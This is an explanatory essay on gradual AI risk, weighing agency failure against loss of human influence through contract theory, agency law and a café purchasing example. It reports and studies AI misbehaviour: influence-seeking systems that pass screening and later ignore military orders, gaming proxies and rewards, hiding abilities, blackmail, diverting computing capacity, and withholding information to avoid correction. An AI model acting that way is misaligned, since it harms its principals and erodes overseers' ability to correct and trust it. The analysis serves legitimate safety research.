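# What to Do About Gradual AI Risk: Fixing AI Agents or Preserving Human Influence

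## Two accounts of how people could lose out while output grows

Gradual AI risk is the possibility that people lose out to artificial intelligence over years or decades, through the ordinary use of AI systems in firms and governments, while the economy keeps growing. In the better-known scenario, a single very capable system suddenly seizes power. Writers on gradual risk describe the loss in two ways. Under the agency-failure framing, AI systems do work that looks finished but gives the people paying for it less of what they wanted. Under the influence-erosion framing, people's share of control over the economy and the state shrinks, which can happen even if the systems do their jobs.

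Economists describe agency failure in terms of principals, who delegate tasks, and agents, human or machine, who carry them out. Shareholders, for example, are principals, and the managers they appoint are agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the definition of agency given in 1976 by the economists Jensen and Meckling, who described it as a contract that delegates a service along with some authority to make decisions. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what a given person or group wants, so the term means little unless we specify which person or group. A lending system can be aligned with the bank that owns it but badly misaligned with the bank's customers.

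The influence erosion account also uses the term leverage, which means the ability to make an institution respond because it needs something people can withhold, such as labour, taxes, purchases, votes or obedience. Strikes and boycotts work this way.

### Christiano's scenario

The two framings became distinct in an argument between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. It began with Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which described the problems he thought most important if nobody solves intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its users want.

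Part of the scenario depends on the fact that trial and error works well for any goal that can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no quick measure of success. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to help far more with measurable goals. It would do more to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and more to increase people's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. In the scenario, people give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. The proxies work for a time, but eventually pursuing them no longer serves the real aims. Police forces that need fewer complaints end up suppressing complaints. Investors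 try to use their profits to change the world, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have.

Christiano expected people to fix the proxies at first. But as the arrangement grows more complex, the repair itself becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people delegate it to systems that pursue some measurable objective of their own. There may be no clear moment of alarm. "People really will be getting richer for a while," Christiano wrote, and the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest.

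The rest of the scenario concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through a great many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for purposes of its own would also score well, because good performance is how it gets deployed and trusted. Christiano thought such systems likely because a wide variety of goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He also gave a reason for doubt: training changes behaviour gradually, and may reach roughly the right goals before any system is sophisticated enough to play along. Once influence-seeking systems exist, screening for good behaviour mostly rewards the appearance of it. They would stay useful and innocuous until some shock, a war or a serious cyberattack, after which people could not recover from many of them failing together. It might also happen quietly, with military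 leaders giving an order and finding that an automated force ignores it. (Some readers took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied in the comments that control of the military was a central example.)

### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read all this as an extreme claim about principals and agents. He named this reading to criticise it, and nobody in the exchange defended agency failure on the scale he described.

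Hanson distinguished two problems, agency rents and agency failure. An agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to get the work done. The agent can collect it because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything the agent knows and does. Agency failure occurs when the principal gets less of what it wants, whether or not the agent gains anything.

Hanson's main argument was that if people do twice as much through agents and get about twice the value, they probably also lose about twice as much to agency problems. To use invented figures, if delegated work could be worth 100 to a principal and agency problems take away 10, the principal gets 90. After a doubling, the work could be worth 200 and the loss would be 20, so the principal would get 180. The loss would have to grow much faster than the work to leave people worse off than when they started, and Hanson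 knew of nothing in the large academic literature on agency to support that.

According to the literature, agency problems get harder with hidden information, hidden actions, noisy measures of results, impatience, risk aversion, agents with few substitutes and agents who can coordinate. Intelligence is not on that list, and economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents already, yet the rents in them are still typically modest. Hanson asked readers to picture a rich twelve-year-old who has to hire people to manage a fortune. It is far from obvious that the child does worse as the candidates get smarter, and he suspected the opposite. He concluded that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different.

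This is a good argument against confident talk of an agency catastrophe, but it is weaker than it looks as evidence that the losses will be small. For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched the literature and asked several contract theorists for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and found only two papers. The comforting result about clever agents therefore comes almost entirely from models in which the principal is at least as clever, and economists have hardly studied cases like the twelve-year-old monarch. Most of the models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, and their conclusions change a good deal with their assumptions. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing work gives little evidence either way.

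More recent work slightly favours Hanson's view of the size of the problem. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modelled an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity from their owners' work. The central parameter values imply little diversion "for now". But those values came from asking frontier AI models for plausible figures, which is weak evidence, and the adverse scenarios imply much greater losses.

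Hanson also objected to the timing, arguing that even a severe agency problem would not justify work so far in advance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he compared such work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. He advised waiting until problems appear in substantial form. That point has passed, and Pinter's paper starts from the observation that firms increasingly delegate real resources to AI agents.

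### Ordinary rents, smaller share

Christiano answered that he had not been describing an agency problem. Hanson told AI Impacts that this left him "kind of baffled", because he had thought the agency problem was the whole point of the post. As he understood it, the remaining worry was about the redistribution of wealth, which any large social change can cause.

Carlier and Davidson then asked Christiano whether the scenario implies extremely high rents. He said it does not. The rents may be of an ordinary size, and AI probably still raises people's absolute wealth. But the rents enrich AI systems as a group, which gives humans, until then the only superpower, a competitor. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it ends in conflict. He thinks people still lose because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future".

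Principals have always paid ordinary rents to their agents, but these rents could cause people as a whole to lose ground if AI systems collect them. When a manager or contractor takes more than the job required, the money stays with a human being. If AI systems do the same work and take the same percentage, it leaves human hands. The damage comes later, outside the delegated task. Carlier and Davidson compare it to a worker who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots her employer, which is very bad for the employer but would not show up in a measure of agency rents.

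The argument depends on AI systems being able to earn and keep rents. Hanson and Christiano agree that without rents, the wealth AI generates would go to its human owners. Carlier and Davidson point out that a system which its operators switch off after each run has little means of carrying anything forward. Competition could also limit rents, since AI systems are easy to copy and rival agents bid rents down. After a reader challenged them on this point, Carlier and Davidson changed their claim that agents "will" get some rents to say that they "could". Christiano also allowed, in a clarification, that people might lose ground to those who use AI most effectively, which could happen even if AI systems owned nothing.

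Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable. The 2019 post said that proxies would diverge over time from the goals they stand for, and that people would get richer "for a while". Both claims suggest that things eventually get worse in absolute terms. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, seems to have understood the post the same way. He objected that life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution, even as societies have relied on more and more proxies.

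### Absolute and relative loss

A simple example shows how far apart the two claims are. If output starts at 100, all of it effectively commanded by people, and then grows tenfold while their share falls to 40 percent, they end up commanding 400. They are four times richer than before but hold a minority stake. They would be poorer than at the start only if their share fell below 10 percent, or in general below the old output divided by the new. Any fall in their share is a relative loss, but in a fast-growing economy they lose in absolute terms only if their share falls almost to zero. This helps explain why Hanson found the claim he was attacking extraordinary, while Christiano thought his own fairly ordinary.

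The two framings therefore predict different kinds of decline. Agency failure is a loss of welfare. In its mild form, people gain from growth but get less than the same output could have given them. In the extreme form that Hanson attacked, they end up worse off than before while the measured figures keep rising. Influence erosion is a loss of control relative to AI systems or whoever directs them, and it can happen even while everyone gets richer.

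Carlier and Davidson said it was not totally clear to them why the fraction should matter if people are richer. They guessed that influence is zero-sum and resources are finite, so a smaller fraction eventually means less in total. This seems right for some goods and wrong for others. One person's vaccine does not make another's less effective, but only one side can command an army or hold a majority in parliament. Someone who mainly wants health and comfort might accept a smaller fraction in return for being richer, but someone who wants a say in the law cannot buy it back with a higher income if others' means have grown faster.

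A party with most of the power can also decide later how much the others keep. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, offers the colonisation of New Zealand as a precedent. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and in economic terms the Māori were better off at first. But the prices were low (in 1848 over 30 percent of New Zealand changed hands for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money), and the land let more settlers come. Once established, the British turned to broken agreements, confiscation and war, and a relative loss for the Māori became an absolute one. Clarke treats such precedents as far from decisive, and this is one case among human groups, but it shows that early gains from trade are poor evidence of safety.

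It is less clear how bad the end state would be. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's. Clarke thinks Christiano probably had in mind a world somewhat better than today's, in which human values are only one force among many, but could not see why that outcome should be the most likely.

In practice the two kinds of loss can be hard to tell apart. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described a person who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing really happens, and the person cannot find out what is going on or whom to hold accountable. An economist could call this agency failure, since the agents do not carry out their instructions. It is equally a loss of influence, and neither would show in the person's bank balance. Christiano said that comparing a misaligned AI system to a bad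 employee was not far off, if one imagines ten bad employees for every human. Delegation on that scale would be hard to reverse, because no alternative would be as efficient and because the systems could by then prevent it.

The two accounts differ mainly on whether aligning AI systems with their employers would be enough to keep people from losing out. Christiano's scenario assumes that intent alignment has failed. Clarke worried that a drift away from human interests could happen even with that problem solved. Kulveit and others made a broader case in 2025 under the name gradual disempowerment, arguing that institutions drift from human interests once they stop needing human work and thought. In Clarke's reading of the scenario, most humans are, for the first time in history, no longer required for the economy to function. They then lose leverage, because a firm whose AI systems do exactly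 what its owners ask can ignore a strike.

The agency-failure framing favours ways of judging and correcting AI systems' work: oversight tools, using AI systems to audit other AI systems, and better contracts. For example, in the model from *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the agent's rent generally falls as inspection becomes more informative. The influence-erosion framing favours protecting people's economic and political leverage, as well as the courts, legislatures and regulators through which one part of society can block or correct another.

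## Agency failure and the contracts meant to limit it

The hidden-effort model, which is standard in contract theory, shows where an agent's rent comes from and why better inspection lowers it. A principal hires an agent for a task that either succeeds or fails. The agent can work, at a cost c to itself, or shirk at no cost. Work succeeds with probability p_H, and shirking with a lower probability p_L. The principal sees only the result, which is imperfect evidence of effort because either choice can lead to success or failure. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds limited liability, which means the principal can withhold payment but cannot fine the agent.

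The principal therefore offers a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. An agent that works expects to gain p_H × b − c, and one that shirks expects p_L × b. Working is at least as attractive only if

b ≥ c/(p_H − p_L),

so the right-hand side is the lowest bonus that gets the work done. At that bonus, the agent's expected gain after the cost of its effort is

p_L × c/(p_H − p_L).

To make work worthwhile for the agent, the principal has to pay an agency rent equal to what the agent could have collected by shirking.

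Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time when it works and 60 percent when it shirks, and effort costs it 3. The smallest bonus for success that makes working worthwhile is 3/0.3 = 10. The agent then expects to receive 9, spends 3 on effort and keeps a rent of 6. A principal who could see the effort would need to pay only 3.

The principal can add a monitor that catches shirking half the time and cancels the bonus when it does. An idle agent then collects the bonus only if it succeeds and escapes detection, which happens 30 percent of the time. The lowest bonus that motivates effort falls to 3/(0.9 − 0.3) = 5, and the rent falls to 1.5. The principal's expected payment drops from 9 to 4.5, so the monitor is worth buying at any price below 4.5 per task.

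The rent also depends on the ban on fines. If the agent had assets to lose, the principal could pay 4 for success and charge 6 for failure. The agent would then earn 3 on average by working, exactly the cost of the work, and nothing on average by shirking.

| Arrangement | Paid on success | Paid on failure | Expected pay for working | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no fines | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
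| Monitor catches half of shirking | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| No monitor, agent can be fined | 4 | −6 | 3 | 0 |

With the same figures, agency failure can occur without any rent. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.3 and costs 3, so it is worthwhile whenever success is worth more than 10. But the principal has to pay 9 to get it, and gains from doing so only if success is worth more than 30. For any task worth between 10 and 30, the principal does better to pay no bonus and accept that the agent will make no effort. The agent then earns no rent, and useful work goes undone. The monitor lowers the top of this range from 30 to 15.

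### Ways to lower the rent

A monitor helps only if it can tell work from shirking. If it cancelled half of all bonuses at random, the principal would have to double the bonus to 20, and the rent would stay at 6. A better measure of results can reduce the bonus and rent as much as a good monitor does. If the principal finds a test that a shirking agent passes only 30 percent of the time, the bonus is again 5 and the rent 1.5.

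Better terms also help, though they sometimes look harsh. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, a project is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and makes the two better results equally likely. High effort costs 2 and raises the chance of the best result to five in six. If the principal pays 1 for the middling result and 3 for the best, the agent chooses moderate effort and the principal keeps 2 on average. If the principal drops the payment for the middling result, the agent has enough reason to choose high effort, and the principal keeps 3.5 on average. The agent's rent, its average pay minus the cost of its effort, falls from 1 to 0.5. The middling result is more likely under moderate effort than under high effort, so paying for it encourages moderate effort. However, such finely tuned contracts need exact figures for costs and probabilities, and small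 errors can change which contract is best.

Competition between agents is the most disputed remedy. Wei Dai, the reader who got Carlier and Davidson to soften their claim about rents, argued that agents would bid down their pay until no rent remained. Dai also pointed to a textbook model with hidden effort and no rent. The reply was that eliminating rents would take nearly perfect competition, which rarely exists. Dai then asked for a model in which poor monitoring alone creates the rent.

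The limited-liability model already gives the principal all the bargaining power, yet the agent still earns a rent of 6. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of 8. It would gain 4.2 by working and 4.8 by shirking, so the principal has no reason to expect the rival to work. Rivals could compete the rent away by paying up to 6 in advance for the job, but the principal could have fined any agent who had 6 to pay. In this model, then, Dai's claim holds only for agents with assets. But in *Providing Certainty* (2026), where the agent chooses when to invest and the principal sets a policy instead of a wage, the agent can earn a rent even without limited liability.

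Competition can still help in two ways that don't involve bidding. First, a principal that gives several agents similar tasks can distinguish idleness from bad luck, which tends to affect all of them. Second, the rent is proportional to the cost of effort, c, so a rival with a lower cost of careful work will earn less rent. If c falls from 3 to 0.3, the rent falls from 6 to 0.6. An AI system that can check its work at almost no cost might collect very little rent.

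### What an AI system could be paid in

To apply the formula to AI, we have to decide what counts as payment. The simplest answer is money paid to the company that supplies the system. Dütting and colleagues note that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or per token (a fragment of text), and suggest that a brand using an AI system for marketing could instead pay according to profit or audience engagement. This is the ordinary model with a company as the agent, and companies respond to money. But engagement is the kind of measurable stand-in that Christiano worried about.

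Payment could also be in resources the system can use. Carlier and Davidson proposed replacing the wage with computing power, so that the rent is the extra computing power the system can spend on its own purposes. In Pinter's model, the agent that diverts capacity values both the firm's expected profit and a score from an unauthorised task. No one agrees to give the agent this capacity, so taking it is closer to pilfering than to receiving a bonus. Each further point of score takes more capacity than the one before, which limits how much is worth diverting.

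A third possibility is the reward that developers use in training. Developers can give penalties as easily as rewards, so the ban on fines does not apply, and neither does the rent formula that depends on it. But the reward may be a poor description of the task, or the system may behave differently after training.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have interests that incentive pay could appeal to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says they have none, so there is no taste for leisure or perquisites for such pay to correct. The owner still loses, partly because written objectives are incomplete. A system told to resolve support tickets quickly, for example, may close them unresolved. The system also acts on material its owner never sees and might have rejected. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes systems that look more like self-interested employees. Some have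 hidden their abilities to avoid pursuing a user's goal, and in extreme cases others have used blackmail.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the economic principal-agent model fits when goals conflict and information is uneven, whether the principal is a person or another AI system. They say information is uneven because a system handling part of a task has read text that its supervisor has not, its reasoning is hard to work out from its internal parameters, and its explanation may come after the decision.

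Whether a system shirked or misunderstood its task matters a good deal for the influence-erosion argument, though it may not matter much to the person who loses money. A system that misunderstood its task gains nothing from the failure that it could accumulate.

### Assumptions about the principal

Economists have hardly modelled agents smarter than their principals, but some experimental evidence suggests that greater capability can make agency problems worse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward, scoring higher than weaker agents on that reward but lower on the true objective.

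In the hidden-effort model, a more capable agent may be better at making shirking look like real work, which raises p_L, the probability that shirking succeeds. If p_L were 80 percent instead of 60, the smallest bonus that induces effort would rise from 10 to 30, and the agent's rent from 6 to 24. But capability may also make real work easier or more reliable, and both changes lower the rent. Hanson's expectation that smarter agents do no extra harm is therefore plausible when they use their skill mainly to do the task. It is doubtful when they can use much of it to pass the test instead, so the concern is with tasks whose results people cannot readily judge.

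Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson illustrate the opposite case with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it develops a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A contract cannot penalise an action that nobody has imagined. Carlier and Davidson found very little research on unaware principals. In one model, an employer does not know that a worker can inflate short-run results at the expense of later ones, and the worker does so. Carlier and Davidson thought little could be learned from such models, because the harm follows directly from the assumption that the principal is unaware.

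Hanson disagreed, arguing that supply and demand is also a simple model whose conclusions follow quickly, and it is still useful. He added that real employers are unaware of many things, so economists would have good reason to model ignorance if it explained a large share of agency problems. He thought those who expect AI to be different should build the models. This is a reasonable research programme, but it cannot identify in advance which actions people have overlooked.

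Contract theory offers partial protection against actions the principal did not foresee. Dütting and colleagues present the economist Gabriel Carroll's result that, when a principal knows only some of the actions open to an agent, the contract with the best worst-case outcome pays the agent a fixed share of the value it produces. In the project worth 0, 1 or 7, a half share gives the agent an expected gain of 1 from high effort. The agent will switch to an unforeseen action only if its half of the proceeds is worth at least 1, and then the principal's half is worth at least 1 too.

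The guarantee is seriously limited because every result in the model is worth zero or more to the principal, so an unforeseen action can make the project worthless but cannot damage anything else. The guarantee does not cover Russell's catalyst or any case in which the principal cannot measure the value to be shared.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals can stop agents from abusing their position. In politics, they have often failed to do so. Edward V of England was twelve, the same age as Hanson's imaginary employer, when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. One commenter answered that such stories are evidence only if child rulers lost their thrones more often than adults did, but nobody in the exchange had figures.

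Carlier and Davidson thought it fair to assume that agreements with AI systems can be enforced while the systems are about as capable as people, or if powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They added that people would stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement. Another reader found this debatable, with good reason, since an agreement can fail unnoticed and people may depend on the system by the time they notice. A further reply was that nobody will sign legal contracts with AI systems. People delegate to software by building its motives into it, so the "contract" enforces itself. This answers Armstrong's point about courts, but the approach depends on people building in the right motives.

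### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation, and nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, is incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of every situation, and covering the ones they do think of takes a lot of work. Some contract terms cannot be enforced, just as developers do not know how to train for some aims. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the terms later or have a third party settle disputes.

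Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot trained to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot earns its reward for moving boxes and loses nothing for breaking things, so it goes straight through the vase. A human worker whose contract pays only per box would walk around it. The worker knows that breaking the vase could lead to a bill for the damage, the loss of the job or a bad reputation, and would probably feel ashamed. Courts and custom supply these terms, which the contract leaves out.

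Adding a rule about vases, or even a long list of human norms, would not be enough. The boxes might hold urgent medical supplies, in which case nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to the patients who need the supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system must be able to predict what the surrounding community would condemn, and must give that prediction weight when it chooses what to do.

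They offer this as a conjecture and a research agenda. One of the two abilities can improve without the other. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a current model is far more likely than a box-moving robot to know that people care about vases, but this doesn't ensure that the model will slow down when its score depends on speed.

Economists who study incomplete contracts also warn that when only some of a job's tasks are easy to measure, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. It can be better to weaken those rewards. A firm that judged a support system only on closed tickets, for example, would do better to reward closure less, even though closure is what it can count. Weaker rewards are a partial answer to the failures Christiano described, but they give up some performance on the measured task, which competing firms may be reluctant to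 do.

Incompleteness becomes harder to manage if a system anticipates changes to its own reward. A system that scores well under the current terms has a reason to withhold information that would prompt people to rewrite them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that if human intervention is worse for a badly aligned system than for a well-aligned one, a system's willingness to ask for human input could be evidence about its aims. They describe their ideas about such strategic systems as speculative.

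### What agency law adds

The law has rules for people who act on behalf of others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares these rules with the problems of AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A running example is the instruction to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction does not specify the website, products, customers or kinds of advertising.

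A human agent with such vague orders still has legal obligations. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the law, agents must interpret instructions reasonably, given what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from taking a private benefit from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal or using confidential information for other purposes. This duty fills gaps, so the principal doesn't have to list every form of betrayal in advance.

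Kolt thinks similar duties could guide the design of AI agents, but sees a conflict of loyalty, because for-profit companies build these systems and a system with no interests of its own may still favour its developer over its user. Developers could require systems to disclose conflicts of interest, or presume that an action is disloyal until the system can show how it helps the user. Kolt also doubts that loyalty to one user should be the only aim, because a perfectly loyal agent can harm everyone else. Kolt acknowledges that implementing any of this in software raises much of the alignment problem again.

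The usual ways of controlling human agents work less well for AI. Profit shares and fines assume that the agent cares about money. Developers could try to make an AI care about money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Many AI failures also come from incompetence, which bonuses do not fix. Human supervisors are slower than the systems they oversee, and too much supervision cancels the benefit of delegating. Kolt sees both promise and danger in having AI systems monitor one another. Dismissal may be expensive when a business depends on the system, and the threat of prison or disgrace does not deter software.

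Kolt's case is strongest against penalties aimed at the AI system itself. It is weaker against contract theory as a whole, because developers can still use the theory to set training rewards and customers can use it to decide how to pay developers.

### A purchasing agent

Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to order 40 kilograms of coffee beans at the lowest price, to arrive by Friday. The usual supplier charges $800. A new seller charges $720 but requires the buyer to place the same order every month for a year. The agent takes the cheaper offer, which saves $80 on the first order but commits the owner to spending $8,640 over the year. The instruction didn't mention recurring orders because the owner hadn't thought of them.

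Performance pay would make this worse, because a provider that earned a share of the savings on each order would have a reason to build an agent that takes such offers. The owner could add "no subscriptions" to the instruction, but that wouldn't rule out other bad deals, such as ones that require a non-refundable deposit or supply beans close to their expiry date.

The legal standard of reasonable interpretation works better. A human assistant would probably see that someone who asks for one delivery does not want twelve, and would check before agreeing. A developer could turn this into a general rule that the agent must ask before accepting any commitment that is larger or longer than the request, or that the buyer cannot cancel. An agent that asks about every order saves the buyer no time, so the rule should apply only where a mistake would be expensive.

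The owner also never sees the seller's web page. The page might describe the yearly plan as the normal choice, and the agent might mistake that advertising for information. For the owner to know what was agreed, the agent would have to report the terms it accepted along with the price. If the company behind the agent earns a commission from the seller, the purchase may not have been a mistake. A duty of loyalty would forbid the commission, or at least require the company to disclose it.

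### Who pays for the harm

The café owner cannot recover anything from the AI agent. Under the Restatement, only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent, so Kolt uses agency law as a source of principles and does not claim that it already governs AI systems. Compensation has to come from the developer, from the deployer that offers the system to customers, or from the user. (Proposals to let AI systems own property or make contracts themselves raise separate problems.)

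Traditional agency law ties a principal's liability to control over the agent, so the principal is less likely to pay when the agent is more independent. Applied to AI, that rule would reward companies for failing to supervise their systems. Kolt proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the coffee case, the developer could have added a confirmation step for every customer at once, while the owner could have set a spending limit. This suggests holding the developer liable for a common, predictable trap, and perhaps the owner for an unusual risk that only the owner knew about.

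The law in 2026 only partly settles who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Kolt treats the division of liability among developers, deployers and users as an open problem. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems and places duties on companies that substantially modify them, but a duty owed to a regulator does not in itself compensate a victim. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability addresses compensation more directly. It counts software as a product, and its text covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. However, it mainly concerns injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a café owner with an unwanted coffee contract. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though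 the injured party still has to prove the rest of the case.

The Restatement makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, a rule that adapts naturally to AI developers and deployers. But it limits liability to foreseeable harm, and AI systems do things their makers did not foresee. A strict reading of that limit would leave victims uncompensated in the cases that worry people most. Victims may also be unable to show what caused their loss without records of what the system did, which is one reason Kolt supports activity logs and identifiers for AI agents.

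Liability also changes the hidden-effort calculation. The AI system has nothing to lose, but the company that built it does, so a court can impose the fines that the basic model rules out. In the worked example, these fines reduce the rent from 6 to 0 if the company can afford them. A small developer with few assets is more like the agent in the basic model, which can't be fined. Kolt sees a related risk in the legal standard of care, which expects more from agents with special skills. If courts demanded more from specialised AI systems than from general ones, wealthy developers might avoid building them and leave medical or financial agents to companies that could not pay for the damage.

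## Influence erosion and the two ways it can happen

People can lose their share of control by two routes. In the accumulation route, AI systems keep agency rents and build up wealth and influence. In the dependence route, institutions stop needing people's work and thought, so they come under less pressure to serve people, even if every AI system follows its instructions. The remedies from contract theory help only with the accumulation route.

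Suppose a mining company runs a clinic in a remote town because it needs healthy miners. The company automates the mine, and the board asks an AI system to find savings. The system correctly reports that the clinic no longer pays for itself, and the board closes it. The system did what the board asked and took nothing for itself, and human shareholders still own all the company's wealth. But the townspeople have lost their leverage because the company no longer needs their labour.

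### When AI systems keep what they earn

The accumulation route needs only the ordinary rents that Carlier and Davidson discuss, because even a small rent adds up if the agent can keep and reinvest it.

In a simple model, people start with all the wealth, all wealth earns 10 percent a year, and everyone reinvests the whole return. AI systems manage people's investments and keep one percentage point of the return, so people's wealth grows by 9 percent a year while total wealth grows by 10 percent. After 50 years, people have about 74 times what they started with (1.09^50), and total wealth is about 117 times its starting level (1.10^50). People therefore hold about 63 percent of the total, and AI systems hold the rest.

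| Part of people's return that leaks to AI systems | People's wealth after 50 years (start = 1) | AI-held wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 point | 74 | 43 | 63% |
| 3 points | 29 | 88 | 25% |

People would keep getting richer unless the leak took all ten points of growth. But a one-point leak would halve their share about every 76 years, and a three-point leak about every 25.

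The most doubtful assumption is that AI systems can hold wealth. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) points out that current law generally treats them as tools, products or services, which cannot own or transfer assets. But AI systems could gain control of assets without legal title. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies that AI systems run and people own. The owner of a successful one might rationally let its AI systems use some of the company's assets for their own goals, as a salary. A system could also take resources without permission, as in Pinter's model of diverted computing capacity, or act through a person who lends it a bank account.

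The model also omits spending, taxes and competition. If people spent two percentage points of their return each year and AI systems spent nothing, a one-point leak would leave people with about 50 percent after 50 years instead of 63. Taxes on AI-held wealth would have the opposite effect, as would competition that lowers what AI systems can earn.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, Carlier's co-author, sees no reason why competition would push people to let AI systems own capital. An investor can give AI systems complete freedom to make money, without oversight, and still keep the proceeds. This seems right about legal ownership but is less convincing about rents, because an investor who never checks on a system will not notice what it keeps for itself.

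Better oversight can close the leak, but under the model's assumptions it cannot restore what people have already lost. If people closed a one-point leak after 50 years, their share of wealth would stay at 63 percent, because both sides' wealth would then grow at the same rate. Closing it at the start would keep their share at 100 percent, but the mining company would still close its clinic, because the AI system that recommended the closure took no rent.

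### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the case for the dependence route in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. There is a serious objection to each of the argument's four main premises.

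Kulveit and colleagues argue that two kinds of control together keep large institutions roughly in line with human interests today. People exercise explicit control when they vote and choose what to buy. They also have implicit control, because institutions cannot function without human participation. For example, a government that wants taxes and soldiers has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whatever its leaders think of them.

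One could object that people have too little control now to lose much of it. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wanted a company to switch off a data centre could not reliably make it do so, because the law also protects the company. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that societies fight wars and pollute, but points out that people have become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived because large institutions tend, on balance, to serve them. This is a fair answer, since people with imperfect control can still lose some of it. However, there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have today, so a gradual decline would be hard to prove.

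The next premise is that institutions will serve people less well as they rely less on human labour and thought. Davidson accepts part of this for culture. Until now, a culture had to keep its members alive and productive, or the group that held it would lose out to others. That limit disappears once machines do the productive work.

But institutions may go on needing people for a long time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy that needs both physical capital and thinking, which people and AI systems supply together. If AI remains a tool that complements human thinking, pay for human work settles at a stable share of income, while the share paid for AI services shrinks towards zero. If AI can perform every essential task alone, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, which includes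 computers and robots. In this model, people as a whole become dispensable only if AI can replace them in all essential work. But a single institution can stop needing its workers much sooner, as the mining company did. The paper also cites some evidence of a decline already, from a study that found AI development lowering labour's share of income across European regions.

Davidson makes a different objection, that doing the work is not the same as having control. People might get more of what they want by handing decisions to AI systems that are more competent and better motivated than they are, and refusing could be a grave mistake. Davidson compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

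Someone who hires a good lawyer gains control over a dispute, but only because the client can dismiss the lawyer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence combined with a lasting lack of any realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone is harmless by that definition. The danger is that people who stop doing the work also lose the knowledge and leverage they would need to take it back.

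### Competition and spread

80,000 Hours describes how competition might lead people to hand so much influence to AI. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders, politicians use AI advisers to win elections, and their rivals copy them because it works. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the systems had the better strategy. Officials find they do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

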